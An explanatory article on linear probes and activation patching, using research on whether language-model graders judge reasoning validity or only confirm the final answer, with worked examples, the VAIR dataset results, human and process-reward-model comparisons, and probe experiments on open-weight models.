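# Linear probes and activation patching as evidence of how language models represent reasoning validity

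## Reasoning validity, linear probes and activation patching

Linear probes and activation patching are two methods for studying the inside of a language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers the model computes while reading it. Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with numbers computed from a different text, to see how the model's output changes. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used both methods to study whether a model that grades a worked solution follows the reasoning or solves the problem itself and compares the answers. It's impossible to tell which from the grades alone if the solutions with good reasoning are also the ones with right answers.

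In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR, a dataset of mathematics problems in which flawed reasoning ends in the right answer. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. He first stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. How many miles does he ride between the stops? The answer is 25.

### Validity, correctness and verdict

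Here are five solutions that a grader might see.

- Sound: "After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain. The second stop is 15 miles before the end, so he rides 40 − 15 = 25 miles between the stops. Answer: 25."
- Subtraction missing: "After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain. So he rides 25 miles between the stops. Answer: 25."
- Shuffled: "So he rides 40 − 15 = 25 miles between the stops. The second stop is 15 miles before the end. After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain. Answer: 25."
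- Circular: "The stretch between the stops has a definite length, and 25 miles is the only length that agrees with it. The stretch is therefore 25 miles. Answer: 25."
- Ending in 26: "After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain. So he rides 26 miles between the stops. Answer: 26."

The version with the missing subtraction is shortened from one in the dataset. The shuffled and circular versions change the Henry problem in the same ways Sun and colleagues changed other problems.

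A solution's reasoning is valid if each step follows from the problem's premises and the earlier steps, and its answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. The two are judged independently. "Follows" can be read more or less strictly. The premises do entail 25 miles, so a logician could call the leap from 40 to 25 valid but unexplained, and every line of the shuffled version is true. Sun and colleagues are stricter and require the solution to show how each line comes from what precedes it. Their grading instructions list logical leaps and illogical order among the errors.

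Validity also differs from the truth of the conclusion. "Every bike trip is 60 miles long; the Tour de France is a bike trip; so the Tour de France is 60 miles long" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. The difference matters a lot when an argument is about the real world and the grader already has beliefs about the conclusion, but it matters little for Henry, who exists only in the problem and whose premises are true by stipulation.

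The verdict is the judgement that the model states, such as "Correct" or a grade. It is a property of the grader and can be wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, graded the solution with the missing subtraction on a scale from 0 to 3. In its chain of thought, it noted that the student never wrote the subtraction down, but credited the student with doing it mentally and called the omission minor. It then gave a 3, although solutions with minor errors should get a 2 on that scale.

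The reasoning and the answer can each be valid or invalid, which gives four combinations. Sun and colleagues abbreviate these using V for valid, I for invalid, R for reasoning and A for answer.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning valid | The sound solution (VAVR) | Rarely filled |
| Reasoning invalid | Subtraction missing, shuffled, circular (VAIR) | The solution ending in 26 (IAIR) |

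The cell for valid reasoning with a wrong answer is empty because valid steps from the problem's premises can't lead to a wrong answer. A solution can belong there only if the student slips after the last step, for example by working out 25 and then writing "Answer: 26". How many solutions belong there depends on what counts as reasoning. One of the sample gradings that Sun and colleagues give to their graders concerns a class of 24 students, where the student should finish with 24 − 20 = 4 but writes 22 − 20 = 2. The sample grade is 2, with the comment that the reasoning is correct apart from a small calculation error. On a strict reading, that line is a step that doesn't follow. Either way, researchers can compare valid with invalid reasoning among right answers, but they have almost no valid reasoning to use for that comparison among wrong answers.

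### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly with information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is often written h with one index for the layer and one for the token. A 60-token solution in a 36-layer model therefore yields 2,160 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

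In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "40" in Henry's solution can't reflect the answer that comes afterwards. For their main probes, Sun and colleagues use the activation at the solution's last token, which can reflect the whole solution. At that point the model has processed the solution but hasn't started writing its evaluation.

### Linear probes

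Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on networks that classify images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer and compared it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading and leaves the network as it was. With two classes, such as valid and invalid reasoning, the probe is a logistic regression:

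p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight per dimension of h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the reasoning is valid. The product w·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction w, and the sigmoid function σ maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts w and b but doesn't change the language model.

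Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a typical recipe. They rescale each dimension of h to mean zero and variance one, then minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + ‖w‖² / (2C),

where y is the label, 1 or 0, of each of N examples. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term, with C = 0.1, holds the weights down. That restraint matters because activations have so many dimensions. With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, some w will usually separate any labelling at all, including a random one. So researchers score the probe on held-out examples that played no part in the training. All versions of one example belong on the same side of the split: when Sun and colleagues took ten readings from a single chain of thought, they kept the ten together.

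Choosing the best of many layers also introduces some luck. Yuan and colleagues chose layers by cross-validation on 100 problems, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the rest, and then tested some of the probes on 200 other problems. The score fell from 0.918 to 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and rose from 0.703 to 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences of a few points between probes trained on so little data don't mean much.

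The difference-in-means direction is simpler and needs no training. It is the mean activation of the valid solutions minus the mean activation of the invalid ones. It and the logistic probe can give different results, as six invented two-dimensional activations show. The valid solutions lie at (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1), with mean (2, 2), and the invalid ones at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (0, 1). The difference in means is (2, 1), and a threshold halfway between the two means gives b = −3.5. A logistic probe trained without the penalty on large weights ends up pointing along (2, −1), and this example uses b = −0.5 for it.

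| Reasoning | h | p with w = (2, 1), b = −3.5 | p with w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | (3, 2) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Valid | (2, 3) | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Valid | (1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Invalid | (0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Invalid | (−1, 0) | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Invalid | (1, 2) | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of p = 0.5. The difference in means classifies four of the six examples correctly, or 67%. AUROC is the probability that a random valid example scores above a random invalid one, with 0.5 as chance. The difference in means orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. Raising b to −2 increases the accuracy to 83% but doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same. A probe with a good AUROC and poor accuracy may therefore have the right direction but a badly placed threshold.

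The logistic probe classifies all six training points correctly, but it scores a new valid solution at (2, 5) only 0.18, while the difference-in-means probe scores it 0.996. The logistic probe had fitted a quirk of the six points. The two probes also disagree about whether a high second coordinate counts for or against validity, which is a reason to be careful about speaking of *the* validity direction in a model.

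A probe's held-out score measures how easily a linear classifier can read a fact from a layer. Alain and Bengio point out that a network can't add information about its input as it goes deeper, since each layer works only from the one before. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier with many layers, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. The picture contained its category all along, and the layers brought it into a form that a linear classifier could use. Likewise, in Henry's case, the text already settles whether the reasoning is valid, and a probe tests whether the model has made that fact easy to read off. A good score still needs a baseline, because even untrained layers can make information easier to read. In a small network for recognising digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8%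 to 2% before any training.

### Activation patching

The idea behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly. It may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the internal components of a language model as mediators between its input and its output. For the text "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this rise is the total effect of the replacement. To measure how much of the effect passes through a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man".

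Patching for Henry's solution works the same way.

1. In the source run, the model reads the solution ending in 26, and the researcher stores the activations at the tokens where the answer stands.
2. In the target run, the model reads the same flawed solution ending in 25 and grades it. Say the verdict is "Correct".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the solution ending in 25 again, but the researcher overwrites the activations at the answer with the stored ones. Every later layer and token computes onwards from the replaced values, and the model writes its grade.

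If the verdict is now "Incorrect", the patch has flipped it. The flip rate is the share of accepted solutions whose verdict flips, so 20 flips among 50 accepted solutions give a rate of 40%. A patch can cover one layer or all of them. Patching every layer leaves so little of the old answer at that position that it is close to editing the text, so patching a single layer is a more informative test of where the model stores information.

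Patching can go in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that they test different things. Suppose we are studying the grader's acceptance of a solution. Replacing the activations of 25 in an accepted solution with those of 26 tests whether the activations of 25 were necessary for acceptance. Replacing the activations of 26 in a rejected solution that ends in 26 with those of 25 tests whether the activations of 25 are sufficient for acceptance, and either result can hold without the other.

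Suppose an imaginary grader accepts a solution only if the answer matches its own *and* it has noticed no flaw. If a solution has the answer 26 and a flaw the grader notices, patching in 25 doesn't change the verdict because the flaw remains, even though the verdict depends partly on the answer. Patching 26 into an accepted solution does reverse the verdict. A second grader accepts a solution if the answer matches *or* the steps check out. Patching 26 into the sound solution changes nothing because the steps still check out, so the answer looks irrelevant. The same patch reverses the verdict on the solution with the missing subtraction.

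If patching an activation doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the activation is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the model. It may be, but the patched activation may also affect the output only in combination with another, or another part of the model may be able to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components in real models that take over when researchers disable others, which makes the disabled ones look less important than they are.

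A flip rate also discards information, because it counts a patch that takes the model nearly to the threshold the same as one that does nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Heimersheim and Nanda both prefer the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Correct" minus that of "Incorrect". Suppose this difference is 2 in the target run and −4 in the source run. A patch that brings it to −1 covers half the distance and flips the verdict. One that brings it to 0.5 covers a quarter of the distance, which shows that the activation contributes even though the verdict stays the same. But when the model writes a long evaluation before its verdict, no single next-token score captures the outcome, so the flip rate is the more natural measure.

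The results of activation patching depend on which two texts are compared. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where a model recalls facts by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence and then restoring activations one group at a time. The effects were concentrated in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test but replaced the subject with a real alternative, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The peak, which had been two to five times higher with noise, mostly disappeared. They suspect that noise produces internal states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones of the same length in tokens, as swapping 25 for 26 does.

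Patching detects only what differs between the source and the target, so matching the texts closely limits what it can show. Both versions of Henry's solution omit the same subtraction, so whatever the model computes about the missing step before it reaches the answer is identical in the two runs, and patching can't reveal it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a probe separates valid from invalid solutions on held-out problems with 90% accuracy. The most modest claim this supports is that validity is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. Held-out accuracy, together with controls, is the right sort of evidence for this claim. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several controls, including a comparison with a probe trained on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original is memorising. However, this control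 can't rule out a probe that reads only length. Solutions with a missing step are usually shorter, and a length probe would fall to chance on random labels, just as a probe that detects validity would.

Claiming that the model treats the decoded property as its own judgement of the solution requires further evidence. An activation could register that a line about the second stop is missing without amounting to an assessment that the reasoning fails. Cases where the model's verdict is wrong, such as DeepSeek-R1 giving full marks despite the missing subtraction, help distinguish validity from the model's judgement. In that example, a probe that tracks validity should read "invalid", while one that tracks the model's judgement should read "valid". If a probe is trained only on solutions that the model graded correctly, it is unclear which of the two it learned, because they always match in its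 training data. Even if its readings follow the verdict, the probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to write.

The remaining claim is that the model's output depends on the property. Belinkov's review names the inability to show this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model learn separately and nothing guarantees that the model uses what the probe finds. Experiments have had mixed results. In one that he describes, researchers used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at agreement. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and removing an easily decoded property did not reliably cause a large loss in performance.

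Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give an example in which a probe can decode a value at steps where the model does not use it. They trained a small model to do the same calculation twice: multiply by the next input, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 3, 4 and 5 it should get 13 and then 16. The model has six internal steps in place of written reasoning, and a probe could read the intermediate value, here 13, at all six. Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input and restored the activations from an intact run, one position at a time. Restoring the first step rescued around 80% of the answers, restoring the second rescued around 70% in the earlier layers, and restoring any later step rescued none.

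The 0% shows that restoring a single step wasn't sufficient, but it doesn't prove that the later steps are unused. When Liang and Pan instead cut the answer off from all of these positions but one, either step three or step four alone could preserve most of the accuracy. Presumably the restored third step had been competing with two corrupted ones in the earlier test. Neither test found an effect for steps five and six, where the intermediate value seems to be readable but unused.

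Showing that a grader's verdict depends on something requires changing that thing. If swapping 25 for 26 inside the model flips the verdict, the verdict depends on the answer's activations. Testing whether it also depends on the signal that a validity probe reads requires altering that signal while leaving the answer unchanged.

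## How models grade flawed solutions that reach the right answer

### The dataset and the grading scale

Sun and colleagues made most of the flawed solutions in VAIR by introducing flaws into sound ones. They took problems with reference solutions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, they added problems from ProcessBench, a newer benchmark for finding mistakes in worked solutions. However, the parts of ProcessBench they used also draw on GSM8K and MATH. Each of the resulting 1,001 solutions has a correct answer and one of four flaws, and the researchers checked every solution by hand.

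- Missing premises (258 solutions): the solution stays the same, but the problem loses a fact. If Henry's problem no longer mentions that the second stop is 15 miles before the end, a solution that subtracts 15 has invented a premise.
- Shuffled steps (259): the steps stand in random order.
- Missing step (228): the solution lacks an inference that it needs.
- Circular reasoning (256): Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a new solution that asserts the answer in pompous academic language. The prompt told it to avoid real arithmetic where it could.

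The comparison sets are 861 sound solutions (VAVR) and 861 solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer are wrong (IAIR). Gemini 3 Flash wrote the IAIR solutions too.

The missing-premise solutions have a "correct answer" only in a loose sense. Henry's problem can't be solved without the 15 miles, so 25 is correct only as the answer to the original problem. A grader could not check it by solving the altered problem unless it recalled the original or took the 15 from the solution.

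Solutions are graded from 0 to 3. A 3 means the solution answers every part of the question accurately and completely, a 2 allows minor errors, a 1 is for significant errors such as logical leaps, and a 0 is for solutions that contain nothing correct or rest on invented premises. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as right if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got anything less. Accuracy on VAIR is therefore the rate at which a grader withholds full marks, so a model gets credit for catching a flaw even if it only took off a point for clumsy wording.

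### Results by kind of flaw

The nine models in the main test came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and all write a chain of thought before they answer. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and correctly graded at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 graded 25.2% of the flawed solutions correctly and GPT-5 graded 51.6% correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%, but still gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six.

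The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. They did worse on the MATH problems than on the easier GSM8K ones. For three open-weight models, whose internals researchers can inspect, the rejection rate varied greatly with the type of flaw. The table gives the share of flawed solutions that each model rejected.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
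|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

A right answer alone can't explain why models accept flawed solutions, because the circular solutions also have right answers and models rarely accepted them. Sun and colleagues agree, and argue that the right answer causes grading failures in combination with certain kinds of flaw.

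Missing premises may go unnoticed for a separate reason. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) added an unsupported premise to the question in GSM8K problems. When the premise was about Jones's birthplace, a model asked for a total in dollars replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated $42 without comment. Four models flagged such questions as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise gave them a number to calculate with. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person asking a question can stipulate facts. But a student's solution that mentions 15 miles also supplies a usable number, and a grader with this tendency could accept it even without an answer of its own to confirm.

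The contrast between VAIR and IAIR may also reflect more than the final answer. Sun and colleagues worried that models might recognise Gemini's style in the wrong solutions, so they had Gemini write 240 new ones that imitate the original solutions' tone, notation and layout. Five frontier models still caught nearly all of them, although Claude Opus 4.7 dropped to 88.75%. This test addresses style, but the datasets also contain different kinds of error. One of the new solutions computes 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000, and a grader can see that this is false without knowing the final answer. A solution with shuffled or missing steps may contain no false lines. Some of the drop from 97% or more on IAIR may therefore come from the kind of error rather than the answer. Separating these effects requires giving the same flawed solution two different answers, as in the versions of Henry's solution that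 end in 25 and 26. Sun and colleagues use such pairs in their patching experiments.

### Human graders

If the drop on VAIR occurred only because these flaws are hard to see, people should show it too. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States through Prolific, a paid-research platform. Each solved three GSM8K problems and graded nine solutions to other GSM8K problems, using the same scale and sample gradings as the models. Participants received $10, plus 10 cents for each correct response.

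People solved 80.8% of the problems, and they correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of the IAIR solutions and 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. Their accuracy was therefore 6.3 points lower when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems, compared with at least 11 points lower for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5. People also took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, while the models wrote more tokens when grading VAIR solutions than when solving. This fits the idea that people read the reasoning and models redo the problem, though the longer chains of thought could equally come from a model repeatedly reconsidering an oddity it has detected.

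The human score needs adjusting before it can be compared with the models' scores. People withheld full marks from 16.9% of the *sound* solutions, so part of their 74.5% score on VAIR comes from grading harshly in general. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves 57.6 points. The models withheld full marks from at most 9.5% of the sound solutions, so the same subtraction leaves GPT-5 with between 42 and 52 points and Claude Fable 5 with at least 73. After this adjustment, people score higher than GPT-5 and lower than Fable 5. However, people graded only the grade-school problems, whereas the models' overall scores include competition mathematics.

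People were close to chance, presumably 50%, at marking down solutions with missing steps. That is still well above the 16.9% of sound solutions that they marked down, so participants evidently saw a difference between a solution with a missing step and a complete one. Either they disagreed about whether a solution should lose marks for a missing step, or only some of them noticed the gap.

### Process reward models

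A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the answer. Developers use these scores to train other models and to choose among candidate solutions. Although process reward models are built to judge steps, the three that Sun and colleagues tested on VAIR, along with another model, Jev, caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. The test rejected solutions fairly readily. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, one step scoring below 0.5 was enough for a rejection.

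The conjectured cause is the way training steps are labelled. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers often cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model complete it many times, and label the step with the share of completions, or rollouts, that reach the correct answer. Suppose Henry's solution breaks off after "So he rides 25 miles between the stops", with the subtraction missing. A strong model can redo the subtraction or carry on from 25, and if nine of ten rollouts end in 25, the step gets a label of 0.9. The rollouts measure whether a solution can still be finished correctly from that point, and a strong model can nearly always do that when a step is missing or misplaced.

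*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, provides some evidence for the same conclusion. The team examined ProcessBench solutions that have faulty steps but correct answers. A model trained on rollout labels was weak at finding these faults, though it appeared to do well on the usual test of picking the best of several solutions. Every openly available process reward model except the team's own two caught fewer than half of the faulty solutions. But one of those two, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, also has trouble with VAIR.

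*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) offers a different explanation for why models give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. Even a failed solution usually has several correct steps before its first error, so correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. This imbalance is present in PRM800K, whose labels come from people rather than rollouts. Sun and colleagues present the conjecture as speculation. A direct test would train two process reward models that differ only in where their labels come from and compare them on VAIR.

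### What graders write before their verdicts

To find out how the models arrive at their grades, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sort the graders' chains of thought by workflow and by how the grader treats the flaw. The workflow is either *independent solving*, where the grader solves the problem first and then compares answers, or *step tracing*, where it goes through the student's solution line by line. The treatment of the flaw is *blind endorsement* if the grader misses it, *forced rationalization* if the grader detects something odd and invents an excuse for it, and *strict rejection* if the grader identifies and penalises the flaw.

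Independent solving was common on VAIR and IAIR, and less common on sound solutions. Blind endorsement and forced rationalization were frequent on VAIR but rare on IAIR, where the answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of answer confirmation bias, the tendency to accept flawed reasoning because it ends in the expected answer.

A grader can reasonably start by solving the problem itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a model which can't tell whether an answer is right may not be able to assess the reasoning either. But this approach fails when the grader compares answers instead of reading the steps. Haiku's instructions define independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so they have no category for a grader that solves the problem and then reads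 the steps carefully.

The instructions also told Haiku that the student's solution contained a deliberate flaw, so a grader that saw the omission and sincerely considered it harmless could only count as rationalizing.

The labels are also noisy. The authors annotated 100 chains of thought and agreed with Haiku on 73% of the workflows and 75% of the treatments of the flaw. For the workflows, random labelling with the same frequencies would produce about 51% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.45. Compared with the authors, Haiku overcounted both independent solving and failures. It labelled 47 chains as independent solving, while the authors labelled 38. It also put 17 of the 65 chains that the authors classed as strict rejection in one of the two failing categories. Overall, it must have counted between 44 and 52 failures, compared with the authors'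 35.

One of the published examples shows how hard the classification is. GPT-5.4 grades a shuffled solution to a problem about Jake, who is watching a 52-hour show. It notes that the student's work is in a somewhat scrambled order, finds no real logical flaw and gives a 3. The published label is blind endorsement, but the response fits the paper's definition of forced rationalization, because GPT-5.4 noticed the scrambling and excused it.

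The other example is a circular solution to a problem about Jeff, who has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. Between appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", the student claims that 20 is the only integer that, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, interpreted this as the equation t + 2t = 60 and awarded full marks. According to the label, Astra credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote. The student didn't write the equation in symbols, but did check that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60. A lenient teacher might well accept the solution because this check is correct, even though the derivation is poor.

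DeepSeek-R1, which excused Henry's missing subtraction, and Astra were both tracing steps when they accepted flawed solutions. So a grader can let a flaw pass without first solving the problem itself. For closed models such as Astra, the annotator saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and even a full chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the grade. Sun and colleagues give this last point as the reason for looking at activations.

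### Whether a missing step is a flaw

Models do worst on the missing-step solutions, and people are near chance on them, so it matters whether these solutions deserve to lose marks at all. The instructions to graders were less clear about missing steps than about the other flaws. The prompt does ask graders to check for logical gaps, and logical leaps appear under a score of 1. But in the six sample gradings, a shuffled solution gets a 1 and a solution with an invented premise gets a 0, while none shows a missing step. Henry's solution without its subtraction arguably does answer the question accurately and completely, so a grader could reasonably defend giving it a 3, whereas a 3 for a shuffled solution would contradict one of the samples.

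Other researchers have written stricter instructions. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists skipping or jumping over intermediate steps among the flaws, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts a "jump in reasoning" as one. In its example, a Llama model answers a problem from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, without showing any intermediate calculations. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that go through confused or invalid steps and then suddenly produce the right expression.

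In cases like these, the gap is a sign that the model never derived the answer. In VAIR, the researchers created the gaps by removing a step from a solution that included it. Readers can work out a missing 40 − 15 in their heads, but not a whole AIME problem.

Graders still have a practical reason to be strict. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) examined 112 wrong solutions to research-level problems that a language model had scored above its own average, and found unjustified compression in 71.4% of them. Because the researchers selected cases the judge had gotten wrong, this figure doesn't measure how often compressed solutions are wrong. It does show that a grader who fills gaps charitably will sometimes assume a justification that doesn't exist.

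Madiraju ran the closest independent test of missing steps. Four models with up to 26 billion parameters read solutions to GSM8K problems and judged whether the answer followed. They passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions from which he had deleted a required step, and flagged at most 3.3% of the intact ones. One model answered "valid" 148 times out of 150, so its result is uninformative. The largest flagged 29.3% of solutions with a fabricated fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Madiraju considers it defensible to pass a solution with a deleted step, because a judge who can infer the step may rightly say that the answer follows. He suggests repeating the test with an explicit instruction that every step must be present.

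Sun and colleagues came close to doing this with the open-weight models. To sort solutions for their probes, they used a second prompt with only two verdicts. It told the model to grade a solution with logical gaps or leaps as incorrect, even if the final answer was right. GPT-oss-20B still accepted 59% of the missing-step solutions in the table above, Qwen3-235B 62% and Qwen3-4B 86%. Vague instructions can't explain much of this acceptance, unless the models didn't treat skipping one easy subtraction as a gap.

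The disagreement is partly about whether a step may rely on premises it doesn't cite. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a flawed proof that infers "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing Rule 5, which justifies the inference in a correct proof. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the language models serving as judges accepted it. The verifier checks whether the conclusion follows from what the step cites. If Rule 5 is among the problem's premises, as its numbering suggests, the conclusion follows from the premises as a whole, and the judges were right by that standard.

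Experts disagree in the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two human examiners graded a Thai bar-exam essay that reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. One objected to the omission, while the other thought the provision was implicit and the conclusion well supported. The language models' assessments matched the second examiner's. *C2-Faith* (2026) treats completeness as a matter of degree. It deletes 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle of correct solutions to test whether judges can assess how much is missing.

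Omissions are also hard to spot where there is no right answer to confirm. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one explanation each of a moral judgement about a pictured scene and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported errors in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission and 15.5% of those without errors. Models also had more trouble with omissions. Half of the explanations ended in a verdict that contradicted the benchmark's label, so this difficulty doesn't seem to depend on a correct conclusion. Agreement with the verdict may still play a part, since people who agreed reported fewer errors, but finding an error could also have made people disagree.

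GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. Even if these include all 228 solutions with a missing step, and we excuse all of those, it accepted at least 256 of the other 773, or 33%. The same calculation gives at least 67% for o1. Claude Fable 5 accepted only about 166 solutions, fewer than the 228 with a missing step, so all of them could be terse solutions that a reasonable teacher would pass.

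## Probes on models that grade solutions

Sun and colleagues probed OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, all open-weight models. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Most of the published detail is about GPT-oss-20B.

The researchers used each model's "Correct" and "Incorrect" verdicts to form three groups.

- Group A: sound solutions that the model accepts.
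- Group B: flawed solutions with correct answers that the model accepts.
- Group C: flawed solutions with correct answers that the model rejects.

Henry's solution with the missing subtraction belongs in Group B if the model accepts it and in Group C if the model rejects it. The verdict matches the validity of the reasoning in Groups A and C but not in Group B.

If GPT-oss-20B's rejection rates for each flaw hold for all 1,001 flawed solutions, it accepted about 432 and rejected about 569.

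| Flaw | Group B (accepted) | Group C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 16 | 240 |
| Missing premises | 82 | 176 |
| Missing step | 134 | 94 |
| Shuffled steps | 200 | 59 |

Shuffled solutions make up almost half of Group B, compared with a tenth of Group C. Circular solutions make up 42% of Group C and hardly any of Group B.

### The static probe

The static probe reads only the activations at the last token of the solution. Sun and colleagues trained it on Groups A and C to predict whether the reasoning is valid. On held-out solutions from these groups, its accuracy peaked at about 89% at layer 18 of GPT-oss-20B. A probe that always predicted "valid" would be at most about 60% accurate, even if GPT-oss-20B had accepted all 861 sound solutions. The activations therefore differ between sound solutions that the model accepts and flawed ones that it rejects.

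The researchers then applied the probe to Group B, which they had not used in training, and it classified fewer than half of these solutions as invalid. Results were similar for the Qwen models. Probes on these models had high accuracy on held-out solutions from Groups A and C, mostly in the middle and later layers, but performed at chance or worse on Group B. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

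A probe's accuracy on Group B is more usefully compared with how often the same probe labels sound solutions invalid than with 50%. Every solution in Group B is flawed, so a probe could score 0% or 100% just by giving every solution the same label. Suppose a probe labels 45% of Group B invalid, and 11% of the sound solutions in Group A. Its accuracy on Group B is below 50%, but it flags flawed solutions about four times as often as sound ones, so the activations for the two groups must differ.

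A control experiment shows the same problem. Sun and colleagues retrained the probe on random labels, and its accuracy on held-out solutions from Groups A and C fell to chance, as it should. On Group B, accuracy was around chance or worse with both random and real labels. A probe that has learned nothing can therefore score about the same on Group B as one trained on the real labels, and the score depends mostly on how readily a probe outputs "invalid".

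The static probe's training data also contained few examples of the flaws most common in Group B. If the probe learned mainly to detect circular prose, it would do well on Group C and badly on shuffled solutions, whatever their answers were. Or it may have learned to predict the verdict instead of validity, in which case it should fail on Group B in particular.

### The oracle probe

Sun and colleagues trained an "oracle probe" on all three groups to test whether the static probe failed only because it had never seen such cases. The oracle probe's training data included accepted flawed solutions labeled "invalid". For GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on Group B was still near chance. They conclude that Group B's activations are "linearly inseparable from valid reasoning regardless of training exposure".

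The results for the Qwen models don't support such a strong statement. The oracle probes showed a different pattern for each model, and the only common finding was that accuracy was generally lower on Group B than on Group C. That would be true even if a probe got 70% on Group B and 95% on Group C.

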